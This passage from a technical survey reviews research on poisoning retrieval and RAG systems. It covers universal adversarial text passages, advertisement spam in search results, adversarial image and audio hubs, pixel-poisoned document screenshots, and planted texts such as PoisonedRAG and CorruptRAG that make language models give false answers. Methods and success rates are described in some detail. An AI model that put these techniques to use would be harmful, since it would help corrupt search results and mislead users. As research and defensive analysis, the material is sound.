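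|---|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 | The same question, for 50 questions in turn | 100% on all nine retrievers, always in first place |
| A sample of questions on one subject | 10 | Unseen questions on that subject, for eight subjects | More than 50% on average on six of nine |
| A sample of 25,000 general questions | 100 | About 7,000 unseen questions on all subjects | About 5 to 20% on most retrievers |

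An attacker who knows the exact question often doesn't need an optimiser. The attacker's message never reached the top 10 on its own, but pasting the question after it put the passage there for 31 to 96% of questions, depending on the retriever. Zhong and colleagues' method did better than pasting the question on some retrievers and worse on others. GASLITE ranked the passage first every time.

When the attack targeted a single subject, crude methods no longer worked on almost any retriever. Pasting in sample questions failed on all of them except the Contriever models. The ten GASLITE passages made up only about one in every 900,000 passages in the corpus, yet all nine retrievers, including the three where they did worst, placed at least one in the top 100 for nearly every question. A system that passes a long list of candidates to a second ranking stage would often include one of these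 passages in that list.

General questions were much harder to target. GASLITE reached 5 to 20% of them in Ben-Tov and Sharif's test. With 100 passages, the older HotFlip attack stayed below 6%, and pasted questions never appeared even in the top 100. Zhong and colleagues reached 12 to 35% of MS MARCO queries with only fifty passages on the four retrievers other than Contriever, but their earlier test was easier and less realistic because it counted the top 20, required no readable message and fed the tokens directly to the encoder.

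A better optimiser would add little when the target is a single subject. Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated how often a vector at the exact centre of each query group would be retrieved if someone could find a text that produces it. GASLITE's ten passages achieved most of that rate on every retriever. The centre may not be the best position, so the calculated rate is a strong reference point rather than a strict upper limit. For general questions, the same calculation showed that success would keep rising with more passages, up to at least 1,000.

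These nine retrievers are fairly small and mostly date from before 2024, so the team also tried newer designs, including two built on large language models. GASLITE again succeeded on every exact question. On single subjects, Qwen3-Embedding and GTE-ModernBERT were about as vulnerable as the average of the nine. Stella, the largest model tested, was slightly more robust, but this may be partly because the team had not tuned the optimiser's settings for a model of that size.

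*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2025), by Xian, Wang and colleagues, uses "universal" in a different sense. They tested 225 combinations of corpus, retriever, query and planted information, using medical questions, and found the retrieval systems vulnerable throughout. Their attack is universal because it works across these combinations and can carry many kinds of information, such as personal data. But a planted document is retrieved only when somebody asks a question the attacker chose beforehand, so it isn't universal in the sense of matching questions on any subject.

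### Why Contriever misled earlier work

Much of the research before GASLITE tested attacks on Contriever, which made universal documents look more dangerous than they are on most retrievers. Against Contriever, Ben-Tov and Sharif needed only one passage to reach the top 10 for every test question on a subject, and even pasted questions did well.

Contriever appears to be vulnerable mainly because it uses the dot product and lets an optimiser produce very long vectors. On the collection of debating arguments, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas measured an average vector length of 8.51 for adversarial passages in Contriever, compared with 1.69 for ordinary ones. In Dragon+, a more recent retriever that also uses the dot product, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65, and the attacks did much less damage. When Zhong and colleagues ranked their Contriever passages by cosine similarity, which ignores length,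 the retrieval rate fell from 99.4% to zero. The original attack therefore depended on length, but Contriever might still be vulnerable with cosine similarity, because they had not optimised the passages for it.

Training data may also matter. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that retrievers are easier to attack on queries unlike those they were trained on, and Contriever was never trained on MS MARCO. The rerun by Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas gives this some support. One passage reached 62.3% of MS MARCO queries in Contriever but only 9.8% in Contriever-ms, which was trained on that collection. However, fifty passages reached more than 95% of queries in both.

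Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the attack's success varied with how narrow the retriever's embedding cone was and how diverse the questions were, but left the causes to later work. Nobody has yet shown, for example, that retraining a retriever to spread out its embeddings would protect it.

### Promoting an invented phone

In the test closest to ordinary advertising, Ben-Tov and Sharif promoted a fictional phone brand. They had a language model write 150 questions that a phone buyer might ask. They also added 200 passages promoting real brands to MS MARCO, and some of these passages answered the questions directly. The attacker received half of the questions and wrote ten passages for the fictional brand, using a joke advertisement for a phone that deletes its owner's photos and sets alarms for 3 a.m.

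Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top 10. After optimisation, the ten passages appeared for 76.2% of held-out test questions. The invented brand was therefore about as visible as the iPhone, which appeared for 77.5%, even though about 115,000 passages in the corpus mentioned the iPhone or related terms. Real brands with more passages were not always more visible. OnePlus, with 77 passages, appeared for 16.2% of questions, while Xiaomi, with 212, appeared for 7.5%.

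The effect on competitors was small. The iPhone dropped to 75.0%, the Pixel from 68.8% to 65.0% and OnePlus from 16.2% to 15.0%, while Samsung's Galaxy and Xiaomi did not drop. The percentages all match multiples of 1.25 points, so the test set probably contained 80 questions, and the iPhone would have lost two of them. The attacker gained a place in the results without pushing the other brands out because ten places leave room for several brands.

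The experiment tested only one product category and one retriever, E5, which is among the more vulnerable cosine retrievers. Phone questions also resemble one another, which makes a concept-specific attack easier. The 76% figure is therefore not a reliable guide to other retrievers or products. The advertisement still fits the description of spam, because it succeeded without offering the buyer anything.

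### Attacks on an unknown retriever

All of these results assume white-box access. HotFlip passages built on one retriever almost never work on another. Zhong and colleagues found a retrieval rate below 0.5% even between the closely related Contriever and Contriever-ms, and no transfer between different families. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas repeated the test with seven retrievers, each as source and target, and most rates between different retrievers were 0.0%. They suspect the search exploits features of one model's token vectors that other models don't share. An attacker using this method therefore has to find out which retriever a service runs.

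Other kinds of search also resist these passages. None of the fifty passages built for Contriever appeared in BM25's top 20 results. Passages built for BM25 itself had also failed, because a passage of 50 tokens cannot contain the important words of thousands of different questions. ColBERT, which stores a vector for each token of a document instead of one for the whole document, was only partly resistant. Fifty passages of 50 tokens reached 11.5% of queries, and fifty of 250 tokens reached 20.1%. Zhong and colleagues think the longer passages did better because changing a single token has less effect when the score combines many vectors.

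Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas cut the time needed to produce a 50-token adversarial passage on one graphics processor from about 4 hours with the original code to 15 minutes. They did this by comparing each candidate with the mean of the queries in a batch instead of with every query separately. Fifty passages now take about 12 hours instead of 200. The faster version worked about as well overall, though its results for a single passage varied a good deal with the starting text.

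The same team also tested an attack that needs no sample queries. They grouped passages from the corpus itself and optimised an adversarial passage to match the centre of each group. They added adversarial passages equal to 0.01% of the corpus size, which was about six passages for a financial collection and one for the debating collection. In both collections, the retrieval rate was above 80% for both Contriever models, while Dragon+ and both versions of DPR were barely affected. The debating collection suits this method unusually well because its queries are whole arguments of about 190 words, which resemble the documents. The attacker still needs full access to the retriever, and must also see part of the corpus.

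### Fluent text and attackers with less access

Filters and moderators can easily spot gibberish, and GASLITE also has a version that produces more fluent text. Three papers from 2026 try to make attacks more realistic, but each gives up some of the reach that makes a universal document attractive to spammers. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) generates fluent documents that each target one question. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write planted text for systems the attacker knows nothing about. *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who doesn't know the questions either, but who mainly wants to make an existing document harder to find.

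| Attack | Access to the retriever | Knowledge of the questions | Knowledge of the corpus | Purpose of one altered or added document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Full | A large sample | A passage to start from | To match a group of questions |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | Full | The exact question, or a sample | None | To match one question or a group |
| Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, version without queries | Full | None | A sample of passages | To match whatever resembles a group of passages |
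| Qian | Full access to one retriever, tested on others | The exact question | The top-ranked passage for the question | To match one question |
| Hu and colleagues | None, but the attacker has substitutes | The question, though users may word it differently | None | To match one question |
| Li, Cao and colleagues | None, but the attacker has a substitute | None | Only the document itself | To disappear from the results |

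Qian starts with the passage that already ranks first for the target question. An optimiser changes some of its words while limiting perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. A language model then adds a sentence with the false answer. Qian tested one such document for each of 3,452 questions from Natural Questions, in a corpus of 361,000 passages. Contriever ranked the matching document in its top 10 for 84.6% of the questions. The documents had an average perplexity of 32.4, close to the 28.4 of ordinary passages, whereas passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method averaged 847.2.

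Without any changes, these documents also reached the top 10 for between 57.2% and 72.8% of questions on five retrievers for which Qian had not optimised them, including ColBERT and two commercial embedding models. HotFlip passages had almost entirely failed this test, probably because a string of fragments ranks highly only on the model that produced the gradients, while any competent retriever will highly rank a readable passage about the question's subject. Qian built the index used to attack the commercial models, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have placed the documents in a live service.

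Success also fell in larger corpora, where more passages compete for the top ranks, from 86.4% with 100,000 passages to 74.2% in a sampled test with 21 million. Qian's comparison with other attacks needs some caution. Qian found that GASLITE reached the top 10 for only 72.1% of MS MARCO questions on Contriever, while Ben-Tov and Sharif had reported 100% for exact questions on the same collection and retriever. Qian rewrote the competing methods for a common test and used a fluent form of GASLITE, which probably explains much of the difference.

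Ten annotators with experience in language research then judged 150 documents of each type. They flagged 14.7% of the new documents as suspicious, twice the rate for genuine ones (7.3%) but far below the rate for those made with Zhong and colleagues' method (83.3%). The difference between the new and genuine documents was not statistically significant, but Qian warns that a larger sample might well show a significant one. The result therefore does not prove that readers can't tell the two apart.

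Each fluent document targeted only one question, so the attacker needed 3,452 documents for 3,452 questions, nearly 1% of the corpus, and had to know each question in advance. This suits someone who wants to change the answer to a particular question, such as whether a certain product is safe. But someone who wants an advertisement to appear across a whole subject would have to guess the questions one by one.

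Hu and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot realistically know the exact question, even for a single target. People word the same question differently, and slight rephrasing could halve the effectiveness of earlier attacks in the researchers' tests. Chunking is a second obstacle, because splitting the planted text may separate the part that gets it retrieved from the part that carries the message. Benchmarks with very short documents hide this problem because the documents are too short to be split.

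Hu and colleagues fine-tune a language model to write planted text. Training rewards text that resembles the question, influences a substitute system, survives rewording and chunking, and reads naturally. The resemblance score counts shared words as well as embedding similarity, so keyword search may retrieve the text too. The attacker never queries the target system. They report that the method is up to 1.68 times as successful as earlier attacks at planting wrong answers under realistic conditions, and up to six times as successful at shifting opinions. The attacker still starts with a list of target questions and produces text for each.

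Chunking doesn't stop every attack built for a whole subject. Ben-Tov and Sharif hid ten of their existing passages about Harry Potter in the text of the first novel, then loaded all seven books into OpenWebUI, a chat application they ran locally with default settings. When the software split the text, it often put an injected passage in the same chunk as part of the novel. An injected passage still reached the top 3 results for 65% of 20 new questions, compared with 5% for the message alone. However, they had built the passages for the retriever used in this test, and 20 questions are too few for a precise estimate.

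*Someone Hid It!*, by Li, Cao and colleagues, assumes the least knowledge of all: the attacker adds ten tokens to a document without seeing the retriever, the rest of the corpus or any user's question. The attacker uses a language model to generate likely questions about the document, then chooses tokens that move the document away from those questions in a substitute model. The share of relevant documents found in the top 50 fell by about 1 to 7 percentage points on average on six of seven retrievers, and hardly changed on the seventh, Qwen3-Embedding.

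Promotion under the same conditions barely worked. Li, Cao and colleagues picked one economics document at random, reversed the method and measured how often the document reached the top 50 for questions to which it was irrelevant. The rate rose from 0.23% to 0.60%. They describe this as a doubled effect and expect to improve it, but at that rate an advertiser's document would reach the top 50 for fewer than one in 150 such queries. A document has to move in one particular direction to match a new set of queries, while almost any direction takes it away from its original subject.

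One of their comparison methods had the opposite of its intended effect. They told a language model which question a document answered and asked it to add words that would make the document harder to find. On all seven retrievers, the altered documents instead appeared in the top 50 results more often, by 2 to 5 percentage points. Apparently, the model had written more text about the question's subject, which the retrievers scored as more relevant.

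## Image and audio spam in multi-modal search

Photo libraries, shops and music services let people type a description and get back pictures or recordings. Spammers who want to place an advertisement in these results have two advantages over attackers who work with text. They can adjust an image or recording in tiny steps without garbling it, and the correct results they must outrank often have low scores.

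### Shared embedding spaces

Older image search relied on tags, captions and file names. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, lets a system compare a picture with a sentence directly. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. CLIP is trained on captioned images by contrastive learning, which moves the embeddings of each image and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. After training, an unlabelled photograph of a dog on a beach lies closer to "a dog by the sea" than to most other sentences. AudioCLIP adds sound, and ImageBind covers six kinds of input.

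The attacker can search for a spam image in the same way as for spam text, by calculating the centre of a sample of text queries and looking for an image that the encoder places near it.

### Changing pixels within a bound

A digital image stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, usually from 0 to 255. Zhang and colleagues let each value change by at most 16, or about 6% of the range. With the values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the attacker's task is to

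maximise cos(E(x + δ), m), with |δᵢ| ≤ 16/255 for every value i

Here x is the original image, δ the change, E the image encoder and m the centre of the sample queries. In each round, the optimiser raises or lowers every value by a small step, using the gradient to set the direction, and brings any value that has passed the bound back within it. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds for each image. The original can be any picture, such as an advertisement, and the altered version should look much the same to people because no value has moved far.

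Changes this small can have a large effect because an image has so many values. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these encoders, has 150,528 values. Suppose that moving one value across its whole range changes the cosine by 0.00004. Moving every value by 16/255 of that range in the helpful direction would then change the cosine by 150,528 × 16/255 × 0.00004, or about 0.38. In a real encoder the effects don't simply add up, so the optimiser has to recalculate the gradient after each step. In a 100-token passage, an attacker has only 100 tokens to change, and a reader can see each of them.

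The bound of 16 is a convention from earlier research on adversarial images, not a measured limit on what viewers notice. In ImageBind, the average image ranked first for 62.8% of queries with a bound of 8, 85.1% with a bound of 16, and 91.5% with a bound of 64, so an attacker gains little from the more visible changes allowed above 16.

### One image for 21,000 captions

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues searched 5,000 photographs from MS COCO, a much larger collection of captioned photographs, using all 25,000 of their captions (five per photograph) as queries. They built each of 100 hubs by taking a random photograph from the collection and optimising it towards the mean of 100 random captions, which made up only 0.4% of the test queries. They then added the hubs to the collection one at a time.

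They repeated the test with 816 sound clips, using written captions as queries, and with 200 bird photographs, one per species, using 5,724 other bird photographs as queries. The table gives averages over the hubs.

| Search | Encoder | Correct item first, before the attack | Hub first | Hub in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | ImageBind | 48.4% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| Text to image | OpenCLIP, ViT version | 48.5% | 84.4% | 98.9% |
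| Text to image | OpenCLIP, ResNet version | 28.3% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| Text to image | AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 62.0% | 87.5% |
| Text to sound | ImageBind | 10.6% | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| Text to sound | AudioCLIP | 6.2% | 58.0% | 85.8% |
| Image to image | ImageBind | 59.2% | 5.5% | 87.7% |
| Image to image | OpenCLIP, ViT version | 59.5% | 4.1% | 90.7% |
| Image to image | OpenCLIP, ResNet version | 22.0% | 20.0% | 77.7% |
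| Image to image | AudioCLIP | 12.1% | 13.3% | 66.7% |

(OpenCLIP is an open-source implementation of CLIP, and its two versions use different designs of image encoder.)

In the ImageBind test mentioned earlier, an adversarial hub ranked first for 21,136 captions, while the strongest natural hub ranked first for only 102. The adversarial hubs started as ordinary photographs rather than advertisements, but the method does not depend on what the picture shows.

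A hub takes only one place in each list of results. In ImageBind, the share of captions with the correct photograph in first place fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share with it in the top 10 fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. Someone who looks through ten pictures will see one irrelevant image and usually still find the right one. A system that gives a language model only the top result would give it the hub most of the time.

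In audio search, the attacker slightly alters a recording rather than an image's pixels. In one example, an altered clip of a barking dog came up for "Soothing jazz tunes" and "A classical concert". The audio hubs ranked first for more than half of the captions, but the correct clips were easy to outrank. Even without an attack, ImageBind ranked the correct clip first for only about one caption in ten.

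### The gap between modalities

Hubs seldom ranked first when people searched with a photograph instead of words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because embeddings cluster by modality (the kind of input, such as text, image or sound). Other researchers call the distance between these clusters the modality gap. In ImageBind, two random images have an average cosine similarity of 0.292, whereas a random image and a random text average close to zero.

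Because of this gap, even the correct photograph scores low against its caption, so a hub can beat it. A photograph used as a query lies in the same region as the photographs being searched, so another picture of the same species can score much higher than a hub that is moderately similar to every bird. The hub still scores above most of the wrong birds, which would explain why it so often reaches the top 10.

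This account fits the numbers, but Zhang and colleagues offer it as a conjecture, and their tests don't isolate the cause. The image-to-image test used a different collection as well as a different kind of query. That collection had only 200 photographs, so the top 10 results cover 5% of it and are much easier to reach than in a normal image search. Natural hubs were also stronger in that test. In the ViT version of OpenCLIP, the adversarial hub ranked first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub.

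*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) provides some support by testing an attack in the opposite direction, with photographs from MS COCO as queries and a corpus of text. With two optimised tokens, the planted text reached the top five for 40% of the target images, and with five tokens it was retrieved every time. The paper also attributes this to the low similarity between photographs and their correct captions. The attacker had to replace whole tokens, so finely adjustable pixels can't be the only reason attacks across modalities work so well.

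### Hubs for one concept

A seller of camping equipment would want its image to appear in searches about camping, not kitchens. Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of aiming a hub at one concept, using ImageBind and MS COCO. For word-based hubs, they chose 100 words for visible things and, for each word, aimed a hub at all the captions containing it. For cluster-based hubs, they used k-means to sort the 25,000 captions into 1,000 groups by embedding similarity.

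| Type of hub | First for target captions | Top 10 for target captions | First for captions in general | Top 10 for captions in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | 28.6% | 61.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Cluster-based | 100% | 100% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

The cluster-based hubs did better on their target captions, but they also came up more often for other searches. An advertiser might not mind the extra appearances, but they make the image more noticeable. Even so, query-bank normalisation, a defence that lowers the scores of items matching too many typical queries, was largely ineffective against concept-specific hubs.

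The 100% figure should be treated with some caution because Zhang and colleagues appear to have tested each hub on the same captions they used to build it, an average of 25 per group. In a later test, they built hubs from captions in other collections and tested them on MS COCO captions in the same cluster. These hubs ranked first for 96.7% of target captions when built from descriptions of sounds, 91.1% when built from descriptions of videos and 71.6% when built from a bird collection. This test is much fairer, although the team used the MS COCO captions to form the clusters. Attackers evidently don't need a record of people's searches if they can guess roughly how people describe a subject.

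Guessing what people search for in general is harder. Universal hubs built from MS COCO's own captions ranked first for about 85% of MS COCO captions. Hubs built from the video captions ranked first for 35.8%, those from sound descriptions for 10.6%, and those from the bird collection for 4.8%.

### Attacks on an unknown encoder

All these results assume white-box access to the encoder. To simulate an attacker without it, Zhang and colleagues optimised each hub on three of their four encoders together and tested it on the fourth.

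| Target encoder | Hub first after transfer | Hub first after querying the target |
|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT version | 76.2% | 0.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet version | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The attack transferred between ImageBind and the ViT version of OpenCLIP because ImageBind contains the same core image encoder. It almost completely failed on the other two models. Hubs built for one cluster on ImageBind also ranked first for all their target captions on the related OpenCLIP model, but transfer between other pairs of models was much weaker. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can often guess the target's design because a few encoders dominate in practice. That may be true of open models, but the results give no reason to expect the attack to work against a company that has trained its own encoder from scratch.

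In the last column of the table, the attacker has no similar model and instead tries random changes to the image, keeping those that raise the similarity reported by the target. This worked to some extent on every encoder, but took up to 100,000 queries per image. At best, the image reached the top 10 for 23.4% of captions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an example image-to-image search application from Pinecone, a vector database company. The application uses a version of CLIP whose parameters the team didn't have. They loaded the 200 bird photographs into it and added hubs built on OpenCLIP. The average hub ranked first for 7.5% of queries and reached the top five for 31.7%. The team calls this comparable to the simulated tests, but a hub built with white-box access to OpenCLIP had reached the top five for 61.0%. The test shows that a transferred hub can work in software the researchers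 did not build, but it is little evidence of how one would perform in a shop with millions of pictures.

### Small collections

These image and audio collections had between 200 and 5,000 items, whereas Ben-Tov and Sharif tested text attacks among 8.8 million passages. In a small collection, a caption may have only one good match. A library of millions of photos could include hundreds of dogs on beaches, and the best match would probably score well above 0.311, the average similarity in ImageBind between a caption and its own photograph. A hub's similarity to the caption stays the same as the collection grows, so the hub should rank first less often. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how quickly its success would fall.

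Websites also resize and recompress uploaded pictures. When Zhang and colleagues built hubs to withstand JPEG compression, blurring and similar changes, the hubs ranked first for 24.6% of captions in ImageBind. This is far below 85.1%, but it still means that one picture can come first in many searches.

### Screenshots of document pages

Many companies search reports and slides that contain tables and charts, which software often garbles when it extracts the text. Newer systems skip the extraction and embed a picture of each page. DSE produces one embedding per page. ColPali produces many, and *DocPC* (2026) describes it as a representative system of this type. ColPali compares a query q with a page p as follows:

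score(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

Each qᵢ is the vector of one token in the query, and each pⱼ is the vector of one part of the page. The system finds the best-matching part for every token and adds up the scores.

The best evidence on what an adversarial image can do in a large collection comes from *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues, 2025), which tested both systems on about 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages. They took the 100 pages that ranked lowest for the test questions, optimised each on about 30,000 other questions, and added them to the collection one at a time. The questions came from Natural Questions, which Zhong and colleagues had used in their work on text.

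On average, one altered page ranked first for 11.8% of the 3,610 test questions in DSE and reached the top 10 for 41.9%. In ColPali, the figures were 10.3% and 26.4%. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that these systems are more vulnerable than text retrievers. This holds for most of the text retrievers in Zhong and colleagues' original test, where a single passage reached the top 20 for at most 1% of questions. In Contriever, however, a single passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of questions.

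The altered pages in this test were visibly damaged because the optimiser could change every pixel, with no tight limit on how much. In another version, it changed only a wide border around the page. Those pages reached the top 10 for 40.0% of questions in DSE but only 9.9% in ColPali. None of the methods worked well on unseen questions when the changes were hard to notice. Visible changes would be a bigger problem for an advertiser than for a saboteur, because people have to be able to read and trust an advertisement.

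A page needs much smaller changes to rank highly when it targets a narrow set of similar questions. Zhuang and colleagues made ten groups of ten similar questions, optimised pages for each group, and tested them on the same questions. With large changes, the page ranked first in all 3,000 attempts. With changes people would barely notice, it still reached the top five for every question.

Zhuang and colleagues took pages optimised on Wikipedia questions and added one to each of ten other collections searched with DSE. The added page reached the top five for 69% of queries in one collection and 53% in another, but for 7% or fewer in the remaining eight, one of which had French documents and queries.

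### Why newer page encoders resist universal images

A second team found newer encoders much harder to attack. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8 out of 255, so the altered page looked almost the same as the original. They optimised the page both to be retrieved and to control the language model's answer. The table shows how often one altered page ranked first among 1,000 pages, with ranges covering three language models.

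| Encoder | Correct page first, before the attack | Attack on one question | Attack on five related questions | Attack on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 21% | 100% | 80–88% | 90–98% |
| ColPali | 67% | 40–60% | 12–20% | 0% |
| GME | 58% | 60–80% | 20–24% | 0% |

CLIP was the only encoder on which a universal image worked, but it was also the worst at finding the right page, so few operators would choose it for documents. GME, which like ColPali was trained for page retrieval, never ranked the universal image first but placed it in the top five for 13 to 19% of questions. The test used only about 20 unseen questions for each image, so small differences between the encoders mean little.

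Shereen and colleagues attribute the difference to the modality gap. When they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, queries and pages formed separate groups in CLIP but lay close together in ColPali and GME. ColPali's scoring method also seems to help it resist the attack. When the team replaced the maximum in the formula above with an average, the universal image ranked first for 25% of questions instead of none.

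The failure of the universal image on ColPali shows that nearly invisible changes were not enough in this test, not that the encoder is safe from universal images. Zhuang and colleagues had more success with a page that ranked first for about one question in ten, in a collection more than a thousand times as large. But they let the optimiser change the pixels freely, trained on far more questions and ran 3,000 rounds instead of 250. They also didn't need the page to influence an answer.

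Shereen and colleagues tested attacks by someone who didn't know the encoder. Pages whose pixels were optimised only on other models never reached the top five, whether the target was one question or all questions. Pages drawn by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did better. They ranked first for 60 to 100% of single target questions, depending on the encoder, probably because they contained readable text about the question. They almost never ranked first when the target was five related questions, and never when it was all questions.

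### Photographs that show something false

*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that targets individual questions rather than many at once. It takes a photograph that answers a question and uses an image-editing model to alter the relevant detail. For a question about how many toes a rooster has, the model would change the feet and leave the rest of the picture alone. Most other attacks on multi-modal RAG put the false claim in text attached to the image, where a text filter may catch it.

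The edited photograph is still about the same subject, so systems the attacker knows nothing about can retrieve it. Liang and colleagues tested 1,260 such photographs with several encoders and with systems that caption each image and search the captions. In collections of 30,000 everyday photographs, the edited image ranked first for 57 to 88% of its target questions, depending on the system. A hub made by altering pixels would probably fail in a caption-based system, because the caption would describe what the picture shows.

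Collection size mattered here too. With one version of CLIP, the share fell from 88.7% among 1,000 MS COCO photographs to 66.8% among 30,000. The edited images also had fairly weak competition, because the questions came from a different data set and few of the everyday photographs probably answered them. An edited image would probably rank first less often in a collection with many good pictures of the same subject.

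Each edited photograph targets one question, so the method suits someone spreading a particular falsehood better than it suits a spammer. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that most attacks on multi-modal RAG assume the attacker knows users' future queries, and studies attacks on medical systems without that assumption.

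## How a retrieved document changes the answer

An injected document changes an answer only if it reaches the top-k and the language model then uses its content. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Several later attacks use a separate part of the planted text to meet each one.

### From retrieval to affected answers

The number of answers that carry the attacker's content is

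affected answers = queries × chance of retrieval × chance of adoption

The chance of adoption is the share of answers that include the document's content when the document has reached the top-k. Multiplying it by the chance that the document reaches the top-k gives the answer rate.

Suppose a service answers a million questions a day, spread evenly over forty subjects, so 25,000 are about kettles. A kettle seller can plant either a universal document or one that matches only questions about kettles. The figures here are invented.

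| Document | Queries | Chance of retrieval | Chance of adoption | Affected answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 1,000,000 | 1% | 5% | 500 |
| Kettles only | 25,000 | 60% | 50% | 7,500 |

Most text retrievers rarely return the universal document. Its chance of adoption is also low, because a model is unlikely to mention kettles to someone who asked about mortgages. It would affect as many answers as the kettle document if its chance of retrieval rose to 15%. With a retriever as weak as Contriever, where single passages were retrieved for about 80% of questions, it would affect 40,000 answers a day, though most would go to people who don't want a kettle.

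The formula works only if the retrieval rate and the adoption rate come from the same queries. When a corpus covers a subject badly, a planted document gets into the results easily and the model has little other information to use, so the two rates tend to rise together. Multiplying a retrieval rate from one experiment by an adoption rate from another can therefore give the wrong answer.

### PoisonedRAG and false facts

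A planted text must rank high enough to be retrieved and must also lead the model to the false answer. These conditions can conflict, since a copy of the question would rank very high but contain no false answer for the model to repeat. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts. GPT-4 wrote a passage of about 30 words supporting a false answer, such as the claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. The team then asked a model the question with this passage as its only source. If the model didn't give the false answer, GPT-4 wrote another passage, needing fewer than three attempts on average. To make the text rank high, the team put the question itself in front of the passage. For an attacker with the retriever's parameters, they instead used words optimised with HotFlip.

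They planted five such texts for each of 100 factual questions per collection, and the systems retrieved five passages per question. The table compares simpler attacks with the version that uses the plain question. The results are for Natural Questions, with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model.

| Planted text | Share of the top five results that the attacker planted | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|
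| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Zhong and colleagues' optimised passage | 99% | 1% |
| A string optimised to make a model give the false answer | 0% | 2% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The first two attacks filled the results but changed almost no answers, so a high retrieval rate alone does not show that spam will reach users. With the full method, the answer rate was 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, and 91% on MS MARCO. It ranged from 88% to 99% across eight language models and all three collections.

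These rates come from an unusually favourable case for the attacker: with five planted texts and five places in the results, the model received almost nothing but false text. Zou and colleagues also varied the number of planted texts among the five results, which better shows what happens when correct passages are present.

| Planted texts among the five results | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
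| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

When one planted text was retrieved with four others, the system still gave the false answer about half the time. Self-RAG and CRAG, two more elaborate RAG designs that check whether retrieved passages are relevant, lowered the rate of false answers on Natural Questions only to 77% and 78%. The planted texts are relevant, so a relevance check is unlikely to reject them. An AI agent that searched in several steps gave the false answer to 52–72% of the questions, depending on the collection.

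The automatic scoring slightly overstated the attack's success. Zou and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. GPT-4 once wrote that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe but that Andrew Lloyd Webber composed it in ours, which counted as a success. When the researchers read the answers themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

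### One planted text against several correct ones

Planting five texts per question takes more effort and is easier to notice than planting one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the attacker to a single text. In its attack, CorruptRAG, this text states the false answer and dismisses the correct one as outdated, which gives the model an apparent reason to disregard the other results. In a second version, a language model rewrites these claims as a connected passage, which can also affect related questions that the attacker didn't copy word for word.

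The tests of CorruptRAG used 100 questions from each of three collections and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. With one planted text, CorruptRAG got the system to give the attacker's answer 84 to 98% of the time, compared with 48 to 83% for PoisonedRAG when it was also limited to one text. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system. These rates don't carry over to advertising, because questions about which product to buy have no single correct answer for the planted text to dismiss.

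How well such attacks work depends heavily on how many correct passages the corpus contains. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), by a team that shares several members with the CorruptRAG team, compared 13 attacks under the same conditions, using GPT-4o-mini, Contriever with cosine similarity, and five retrieved passages. The team then made medium and large expansions of each collection by adding more passages that contained the correct answers. The table gives answer rates on Natural Questions, followed in brackets by a retrieval score that is 1 when planted texts fill the results and 0 when none appear.

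| Attack | Original collection | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% (0.96) | 11% (0.48) | 3% (0.19) |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 89% (0.86) | 14% (0.07) | 0% (0.00) |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 88% (0.95) | 50% (0.40) | 20% (0.17) |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 94% (0.91) | 16% (0.20) | 8% (0.08) |
| An instruction to refuse to answer | 85% (0.75) | 3% (0.06) | 2% (0.02) |

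Most of these attacks failed at the first condition, as the brackets show, because correct passages took the top places and the model often never saw the planted text. In the medium expansion, PoisonedRAG kept about half of its retrieval score but lost more than four-fifths of its answer rate, so the correct passages also reduced adoption. The rewritten CorruptRAG passages had a slightly lower retrieval score than PoisonedRAG in the same expansion but changed more than four times as many answers.

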